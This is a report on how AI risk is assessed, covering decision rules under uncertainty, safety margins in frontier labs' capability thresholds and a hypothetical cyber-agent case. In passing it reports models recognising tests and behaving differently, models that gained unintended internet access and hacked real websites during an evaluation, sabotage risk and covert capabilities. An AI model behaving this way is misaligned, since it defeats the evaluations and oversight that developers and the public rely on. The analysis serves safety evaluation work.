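| The 95th percentile must be below the limit | 0.002, breaks it | 0.000001, meets it |
| The worst value in a set must be below the limit | 0.002, breaks it | 0.1, breaks it |
| Precautionary rule | Depends on how bad the harm could be | Depends on how bad the harm could be |

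The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compares the mean of the risk estimate with its guidelines when a power plant asks to change its licence. The argument for using the mean is that it is the probability of the harm, given what the assessor knows. If a regulator makes many such decisions, the means also add up to the number of accidents it should expect.

However, a mean can be acceptable even when there is a substantial chance that the risk is over the limit. This happens with a factor of 30 in the first table, where there is a 13% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 1,000. The mean also reflects only the uncertainties the assessor put into the model. The NRC therefore asks operators to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result, but it does not want the search for alternatives to be "exhaustive or arbitrary".

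A dispute over Yucca Mountain, the planned US nuclear waste store in Nevada, shows how much the choice between the median and the mean can matter. As NRC (2008) recounts, the EPA proposed in 2005 to judge the site by the median of the projected radiation doses from 10,000 years after disposal, with a limit of 350 millirem a year. IEER's *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Proposed Rule for the Public* (2005) objected that the 95th percentile would be about 2,000 millirem and the mean well above the median. If the doses were lognormal, a median of 350 and a 95th percentile of 2,000 would imply a mean of about 610. The campaign group NIRS claimed that the site's median dose would meet the limit but its mean dose would exceed it.

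In its final rule, the EPA (2008) chose the mean and lowered the limit to 100 millirem, but the American Nuclear Society argued that high values with extremely low probabilities should not skew the result. In the EPA's own simplified model, the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles grew about 100-fold between 10,000 years and the time of the highest dose, so the agency expected regulators to examine the data and assumptions even if the mean was well below the limit.

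**An upper percentile.** Under this rule, the developer has to be 95% confident that the risk is below the limit. The rule is easy to explain, and nobody has to estimate the most extreme part of the range, where evidence is weakest. But values above the chosen percentile don't affect the decision. Estimate B passes because the chance of a flawed argument is only 2%, and it would still pass if a flaw meant certain disaster. An upper percentile is therefore a poor rule for the kind of failure Ord and colleagues describe.

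An assessor who has several frameworks and no good reason to weight one more than another can keep the whole set of probabilities and choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Suppose the frameworks give a $1 billion incident a probability between 0.01% and 1%, so the expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million. If releasing the system now is worth $5 million, an assessor using this rule would wait.

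If the assessor decides by the worst case, a single pessimistic framework can determine the decision, however implausible it is, so the assessor needs a standard for which frameworks to admit. Waiting also has a worst case, which can make release the better choice under the same rule. This would happen if the system would help defenders fix software flaws and its absence could cost them up to $12 million, more than the worst-case loss from release.

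*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a precautionary rule: the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should be enough to take it seriously. It notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The rule's strength is that a developer can't use the imprecision of the probability as a reason not to act.

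But someone still has to say how low the bar is. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One commenter replies that the starting probability for any given decade should be far below 1%. The rule doesn't resolve this disagreement about probabilities.

For most harms, the mean is the best starting point because it follows from the rules of probability. An upper percentile is a useful second check on how likely the true risk is to exceed the limit. When the weights are guesses, the assessor should also show the worst case. A precautionary rule makes most sense for irreversible harms, where nobody can correct the estimate afterwards.

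### Can enough widening forbid anything?

Suppose an expert estimates a risk of one in a million, give or take a factor of ten. Widening that range with Shlyakhter's u = 3 extends it to a factor of about 6,000 either way. If the assessor treats the result as lognormal and counts values above 1 as 1, the mean risk is about 0.9%. With no new evidence about the activity, the estimate has gone from a thousandth of a 1 in 1,000 limit to about nine times that limit.

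Philosophers discuss a similar problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone justifies any demand by naming a large enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply works only if widening didn't produce those probabilities. Ord and colleagues give a better one. If someone fears that dropping a pencil could destroy the world but can't say how, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. Similarly, an assessor can require a plausible route to the harm before widening the estimate.

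A related objection is that the widened part of the range may be invented. When the range is a factor of 100 each way, the most extreme 5% of the distribution accounts for about 84% of the mean, and assessors usually have no data that far out. The problem is worse for the previous section's forecast of 400 attacks a year, because with u = 3, each further tenfold increase in the number of attacks adds more to the mean than the one before. The mean is therefore infinite until the assessor sets a maximum, such as the number of businesses that criminals could attack.

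One response is to stop using the arithmetic mean. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and uses the geometric mean of odds to reach a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter points out that the arithmetic mean of the same distribution is 9.65%, and defends using it with the example of a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean is just under 10%, which would lead you to turn down a good bet.

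The arithmetic mean is right for the decision, but the objection that the upper tail is invented still stands. Cutting off the tail doesn't solve this, because it amounts to claiming that such high risks are impossible. The assessor should report how much of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, say what evidence supports that part, and check whether the decision depends on it. Known facts can also limit the range. For example, a long record without incidents makes the highest values implausible.

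### Cautious steps that multiply

Multiplying cautious values compounds the caution, as happens with the EPA's tenfold factors. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, each with a median probability of 10% and a 95th percentile of 30%. A cautious assessor uses 30% for each and gets 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if the three probabilities are lognormal, the 95th percentile of their product is only about 0.7%. The chance that the true risk exceeds 2.7% is about 1 in 460, so the assessor has unintentionally used roughly the 99.8th percentile. With a limit of 1%, the assessor would reject a system that would be accepted at the 95th percentile.

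Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this "creeping safety". The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a British guide, says that an analysis should be cautious overall but doesn't need to be cautious in every element. It adds that too much caution can harm safety. For example, a developer that spends effort on an exaggerated risk has less left for a real one.

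The usual remedy is to give each step its full range, calculate the range of the product, and apply one margin at the end. That requires an assumption about how the steps are related. If the same unknown, such as the attackers' skill, drives all three, they may all be high together. With perfect correlation, 2.7% is the 95th percentile. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified, and that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to consider. An assessor who can't estimate the correlations can at least calculate both extremes. Here they are 0.7% and 2.7%. A limit of 1% falls between them, so the assessor should first find out whether the steps are related.

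### When evidence is worth more than a better number

Further evidence is valuable if it could change the decision. In the discussion of Bates's essay, the same commenter describes several sets of urns that each give an overall 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. In one, the risk is equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%. In another, there is a 10% chance that the risk is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. Finding out which urn you have would be almost useless in the first case but would nearly settle the matter in the second.

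The agent from the start of the section resembles the second case when its range is a factor of 100 each way. Very high risks account for most of the mean and would show up quickly in a trial.

| Evidence | Mean risk per customer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 100 deployments without an incident | 0.06% |
| 1,000 deployments without an incident | 0.015% |
| 1 incident in 100 deployments | 0.6% |

There is about a 90% chance that 100 deployments would pass without an incident, which would bring the mean below the 0.1% limit. One incident would leave the mean well above it. Debating whether the starting mean should be 0.4% or 0.3% would not change the decision, since both exceed the limit.

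A staged release lets a developer learn about the risk before exposing every customer to it. Suppose 10,000 customers want the agent, each deployment is worth $4,000, and an incident costs $2 million. Releasing it to everyone has an expected loss of about $39 million. If the developer starts with 100 customers and continues only if nothing goes wrong, the first stage has an expected loss of about $400,000, but the second has an expected gain of about $25 million. A contained test that gave the same evidence before release would be better still, and would justify a delay costing up to about $25 million.

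Like any estimates based on a clean record, these numbers are valid only if the first customers resemble the later ones, incidents come to light in time, and each deployment is a separate trial. A staged release should also not be used to learn about a harm that must not happen even once. The developer must learn about such a harm from contained tests and near misses, and delay is worth more because a later correction is impossible.

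For distant outcomes, the assessor can rank questions by how much their answers would change the estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, generated 75 forecasting questions about AI risk, and asked how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The same approach could help an assessor choose between an uplift study and a longer test of the safeguards.

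Sometimes the developer can avoid the uncertainty instead of reducing it. The NRC suggests designing a change to a power plant so that the main sources of uncertainty don't affect the decision. For an AI agent, that could mean withholding access to payment systems.

New evidence should narrow only the part of the range that it concerns. In the example, 1,000 clean deployments lower the 95th percentile from 1% to about 0.07% but hardly move the 5th percentile, because a clean record barely helps distinguish between the low values. Evidence about one step of an attack should not change the ranges for other steps unless those steps depend on it. Surprises should widen the range again. If testers find agents communicating in a supposedly isolated environment, the safety argument is more likely to be flawed, even if no harm has occurred.

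## Safety margins in frontier AI capability thresholds

The rules in the previous section all compare an estimated probability with a limit. Most developers of the most advanced AI models rely on capability thresholds instead of estimating that probability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reviews the policies of 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and finds that most of them compare test results with such thresholds.

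Tests contain errors and models keep improving, so a developer who acts only when a test result reaches the threshold may act too late. The safety margin is the gap the developer keeps between the measured result and the threshold to allow for test error and further improvement.

### How a margin replaces a probability

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at solving 60% of a set of realistic hacking tasks, and a new model solves 45%. To apply the threshold, the developer only needs to be confident that the model's true ability is below 60%. It doesn't need to know how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, as it would to estimate the risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this logic strictly, deeming a model's risk acceptable if an assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed capability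 levels.

A safety margin is attractive for a first-of-a-kind system because it requires no base rate for the harm. But it still implies a probability that the model is actually above the threshold, so whether 15 points are enough depends on how large the errors in such tests usually are. If past errors followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, that probability would be about 0.6%. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it would be about 11%. If the standard deviation was 6 points but the tests had also understated ability by 5 points on average, the probability would be about 5%.

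The developer therefore needs a record of testing errors, not of disasters. Testing errors are much easier to record, because testers can retest an old model with better methods and see how much they missed.

A safety margin doesn't correct a threshold that is in the wrong place. If criminals can do serious damage with a model that solves 40% of the tasks, keeping every model 15 points below a 60% threshold doesn't prevent it. Choosing the right threshold requires a risk model of which abilities make which harms possible.

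### Four kinds of margin

An **alert level** is a score, set below the threshold, at which the developer starts extra work such as closer testing or preparing safeguards. It gives the developer time but doesn't usually restrict the model.

An **elicitation allowance** covers abilities that the tests failed to bring out. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, and is unrelated to questioning experts. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record 20%, but a criminal who can check the result and try ten times will succeed 89% of the time if the attempts are independent. Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to try much harder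 than it does.

A **progress allowance** covers improvement in capabilities before the next test. Its size is the expected rate of progress multiplied by the time until that test. The rate should include gains from better tools and further training as well as from new models, because users may get more out of the same model a few months later.

Finally, a developer can use a **precautionary classification**, which treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the developer can rule that out. This works even if no single score describes the ability. It also means that weak tests lead to more safeguards, whereas they lead to fewer if the developer needs proof of danger before it acts.

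### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice makes a margin part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 of its Safety & Security Chapter, published in July 2025, developers normally define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers then have to apply them with a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

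- **The sources of the risk.** For example, a model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out the model's abilities, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards.** People may get around them, switch them off or subvert them.

Like the Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer model", Measure 4.1 gives no number or formula for its margin, but the reference to past accuracy points towards one. A developer could record how far its earlier assessments missed and set the margin accordingly. Here is how that might work for the hacking test, with invented figures:

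| Source of error | Average (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities the testers failed to bring out | 4 | 3 |
| Progress before the next test | 7 | 4 |
| Random variation in the score | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 5.4 |

If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as √(3² + 4² + 2²), or about 5.4. A margin of 11 + 1.645 × 5.4, or about 20 points, would then be large enough 95% of the time. The developer would have to act at a score of 40%, so the model that scored 45% is already too close to the threshold. Adding up separate 95% allowances for each source would give a margin of 26 points, which is an example of the stacked caution described in the previous section.

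A margin for safeguards is harder to calculate because attackers adapt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives results for Astra, a model the company was then preparing to release. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, so this figure is not the chance that an attack succeeds. But a developer who measured its protection by the 91.5% refusal rate would leave no margin for attackers who keep trying.

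Safeguards can also be off without the assessor knowing. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against bioweapons requests had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company downgraded its February verdict. Under Measure 4.1, this should count both as a safeguard that was off and as a past assessment that was too favourable.

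### Anthropic's move from a fixed buffer to written arguments

Anthropic once had a numerical safety margin. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in "effective compute" away from the next threshold. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. The company had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months.

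How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the example of a year in which developers train with three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold, and the buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 of a year, or about 9.8 months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last about 4.9 months. Testing every three months would still be early enough, but every six months would be too late. At that pace, the rule about fourfold increases would require a test after about 3.8 months, provided Anthropic measured effective compute accurately.

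In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made teams run tests frequently instead of improving them. In its published version history, Anthropic (2026) lists where its practice had fallen short of the first policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times or asking it to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

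The new policy required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025, it could no longer make that argument clearly for chemical and biological weapons. As a precaution, it released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, the third of its AI Safety Levels, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating that research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy made written arguments the main method. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which describe each threat, the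 evidence on its models' capabilities and tendencies, the safeguards and the remaining risk. At each threshold, the policy largely calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, rather than a fixed test score or list of safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, defines the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. The first is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, with signs of further acceleration. If Anthropic waits until it observes the doubling, it will have no margin left. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements "may be sensible", but does not set any.

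### The 2026 Risk Reports

The first *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before fully automating it.

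METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by then it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. The absence of such reports is useful evidence, but it comes too late to justify a release, so a safety margin has to protect people until that evidence exists.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that AI systems with access to sensitive work, such as training their successors, could cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month bases its assessment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the harm expected from known misalignment is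 low, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the summary of the argument in Anthropic's report. According to that summary, these claims support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic rates the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible if the incidents made Anthropic less certain. Mowshowitz notes that in one of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

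The higher rating is an example of uncertainty raising the estimate itself. According to the report, many of the other claims depend on the one about covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act without leaving visible traces. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if that claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. With a 1% chance that it is false, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents raised that chance to 5%, the risk would be about 1 in 1,700, even with the main argument unchanged.

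These numbers are hypothetical, and Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but thinks the argument could not have supported a lower one, because one of its eight claims is only that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. He also doubts that considering eight specific routes to harm is enough, since the events at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm, which the report's threat model largely leaves out.

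### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December OpenAI was applying the same caution to hacking, "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high' levels", as quoted in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

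OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after the company reached its conclusion about Astra, says that OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted its network and tool access, and monitored all its uses as an agent, including in training and testing.

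On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If it had waited for confirmation, the model could have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. One case isn't enough to tell how often such precautions are justified, and they also have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including for people who defend computer systems.

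Treating every new model as High is a sound rule when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. However, the classification then no longer distinguishes between models or shows how close a model is to Critical, so a developer that uses this rule needs a separate way to measure that distance.

OpenAI published the framework in December 2023, and the current version dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving towards written arguments, but it describes safety cases as a goal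 and is still writing the framework for them.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the textbook idea of a safety margin. The framework, last updated in April 2026, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The alert thresholds therefore allow for progress between assessments.

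The company may test more often or change the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Such a change is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than expected. But the framework doesn't give the size of the buffer, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a bad test or moving a threshold because it was inconvenient.

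The April version also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that could arise below a critical level. These levels have their own tests and are not alert levels for the higher thresholds. The company applies safeguards and makes decisions about them in proportion to the risk.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
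| Main way of allowing for error | Written argument about the remaining risk | Treating a threshold as crossed when the company can't rule it out | Alert thresholds below critical levels |
| Allowance for progress | Reports every three to six months, with updates for significantly more capable or risky models | Planning for each new model as if it could be High in cybersecurity | More frequent tests or changed alert thresholds |
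| Published size of the margin | None | None | None |

### Progress that uses up the margin

A single release can use up most of a margin meant to cover six months of ordinary progress. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year on an index of many benchmarks. A developer that tests every six months and expects this pace to continue would need a margin of about 7 points for progress between tests. If a new model then scored 5 points above the previous best, only 2 points of the margin would be left, and ordinary progress would use those up in less than two months.

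Written reports can become outdated in the same way. Anthropic's reports may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. The facts in a report can therefore be about seven months old before a new one replaces it, and at 14 points a year the best models would have gained about 8 points by then. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

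A general index can also fail to show a jump in the ability that matters. Mowshowitz compares two measures of Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. On a general index in the August report, it is only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scores 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. An assessor relying on the general index might conclude that such a model has used up hardly any of the margin, even though it has moved much closer to the research threshold.

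Specific abilities can improve very quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, a gain of about 16 points a month. At that pace, the 20-point margin calculated earlier would be used up in just over five weeks. An assessor should therefore base the allowance on the fastest progress seen in the relevant ability, or test whenever a model improves by a set amount instead of on fixed dates.

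### Tests that no longer measure the distance

To check a safety margin, a developer needs a test that can measure how far a model is from the threshold. When a model solves every task, the test is saturated, and the developer can't tell whether the model is slightly or far beyond the hardest question. Short tests also leave more room for random error. A model that solves 20 out of 20 tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 86%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that hasn't yet occurred.

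Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have already seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so the company built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

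If a perfect score is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can act on that score even if the test is saturated. Contamination makes the model look more capable than it is, so it leads to unnecessary caution. Saturation is a much bigger problem when the developer wants to show that a model is still below a higher threshold, because a perfect score on a test for High doesn't show how far the model is from Critical.

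Developers then have to rely on expert trials, staff surveys or written arguments. Expert trials can prove that a dangerous ability exists, as they did with Astra, but a failed trial may only mean that the experts didn't find the right approach. The survey METR criticized had a different weakness, because it relied on staff to judge how much the model could do.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low score no longer shows that a model can't do a task, though a high score still proves that it can. The August report lists this behaviour among its limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models get larger.

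Once a model reaches the highest threshold, its developer has no further threshold to measure a safety margin against. Astra met the Critical threshold, the highest in OpenAI's framework, so the company had to judge whether its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. That judgement is much closer to the risk estimate that thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. The EU Code prevents a developer from running out of tiers by requiring at least one that the model has not reached, but the developer still has to decide what the next dangerous ability would be.

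### The dispute over flexible wording

Developers have good reasons for not committing to exact numbers. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, it wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise margin it needed. Fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires, and new research can make a prescribed method obsolete. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. A year later, the company concluded that the level it had first considered didn't justify stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. Google DeepMind also says that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

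Anthropic gives a separate reason for no longer promising to follow all of its safety recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the world could become more dangerous. This argument concerns what a company should do when the risk is high, but it isn't a reason why a company can't publish the size of its safety margin.

Critics reply that a policy without a defined standard barely constrains the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be and gives almost no detail about the tests. It also notes that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. That gap became urgent when Astra approached the threshold.

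Mowshowitz is concerned about changes to the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026, and its definition of novel biological weapons in May. The new biological threshold depends on whether AI could replace scarce human experts, which he considers a reasonable main scenario but too narrow as the only one. He expects a leading company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when the change affects a decision they are about to make.

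Changing a threshold after seeing the result removes much of its value as a commitment, as critics say, but a developer need not keep a bad test. It could publish the current margin and the reasons for its size before testing a model, and apply any changes only to the next one. Anthropic's changelog already records changes to its policy with reasons, so a similar record for margins would not be a large step. Even a rough figure would let outsiders check whether later progress exceeded the margin.

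Anthropic recognises that companies may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and recommends that independent bodies eventually judge their arguments. Its current policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. Outside reviews can happen before this requirement applies, but on limited terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

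## One hypothetical system assessed in three ways

A developer has built an AI agent, the first that can run cyber operations for weeks without human help. The developer wants to sell it to security firms, which would use it to look for weaknesses in their clients' networks. An assessor has to estimate the chance that the agent causes an incident costing more than $1 billion in its first year, and the developer will release the agent only if that chance is below 2%. The numbers in this case are invented unless a source is named.

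Real systems are close to this hypothetical one in capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the model.

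### Defining the incident

The assessor first has to define the harm more precisely, because billion-dollar cyber incidents also happen without AI agents. Johansmeyer, who compiled a database of losses from cyber catastrophes, found 21 events since 1998, spread across 11 of 25 years, that each cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. If every incident of that size counted, the estimate would start at around 40%, whatever the developer did. So the assessor counts an incident only if the agent carried out most of the attack.

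Johansmeyer set his cut-off at $800 million because $1 billion would have excluded two events, and he left out attacks on single companies, such as the one that cost Equifax $1.4 billion. The assessor includes such attacks because the developer's limit concerns the size of the loss. Estimates of the same loss can also fall on either side of the limit. After the WannaCry attack, CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) gave one firm's estimate of $4 billion and other groups' predictions of hundreds of millions. The assessor should decide in advance whose estimate will count.

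### Two reference classes

The assessor first compares the agent with 40 earlier releases of AI models, each at least a year old. None led to such an incident. The Jeffreys formula for records with few or no events gives 0.5 / 41, or 1.2%, which is below the limit. The assessor then compares the agent with 12 earlier kinds of self-spreading software, 2 of which caused losses of more than $1 billion within a year. The formula now gives 2.5 / 13, or 19%, almost ten times the limit.

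The agent resembles the earlier releases in its training, its safeguards and the way the developer sells it. But none of those 40 releases could work alone for weeks, which is the main reason to worry about the agent. One release can also be a poor guide to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The number of releases is also a questionable measure of experience, because a model can change without a new release. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a simulated network that no model had solved before.

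Self-spreading software resembles the agent in a different way, because it keeps attacking new victims without human direction, but its creators designed it to spread and gave it no safeguards. Much of the record is also old, with about 93% of the losses in Johansmeyer's database dating from 1998 to 2008, and he argues that people now overestimate the danger of cyber catastrophes. The 12 kinds may also be just the famous ones, since harmless programs attract little attention. If the two incidents were the only ones among 125 kinds of software, the estimate would fall to just below 2%.

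Averaging the two classes still requires choosing how much weight to give each, and the arithmetic mean exceeds the 2% limit once the software class gets more than about 4% of the weight. The earlier releases also provide weaker support than their 1.2% estimate suggests. The 95% upper bound for 40 clean releases is 7.2%, and it would take 149 clean releases to bring that bound below the limit.

### The expert panel

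A panel of specialists splits the incident into three steps:

1. Someone uses the agent to attack many companies during the year: 30%.
2. The attack gets deep into enough of their networks to cause widespread damage: 20%.
3. The losses exceed $1 billion: 10%.

The product is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. Panel members estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one has happened, as Murray and colleagues asked their experts to do, so the assessor can multiply the probabilities even though success at one step may make the next more likely.

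The steps must not overlap, because double-counting can make a risk look too low as well as too high. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues left out the attackers' attempts to evade defences because the success rates of other steps already included them. If this assessor added a 50% chance that the attack avoids detection, when the panel's 20% already allowed for detection, the estimate would wrongly fall to 0.3%.

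The panel's 90% range extends by a factor of 5 on each side of its 0.6% median, from 0.12% to 3%. If the range is lognormal, its mean is about 1.0%, which meets the limit. The assessor considers the range too narrow for a first-of-a-kind system and widens it to a factor of 25 on each side, or about 0.02% to 15%. The median stays at 0.6%, but the mean rises to about 3.5%, even with probabilities above 100% counted as 100%. The agent now exceeds the limit, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

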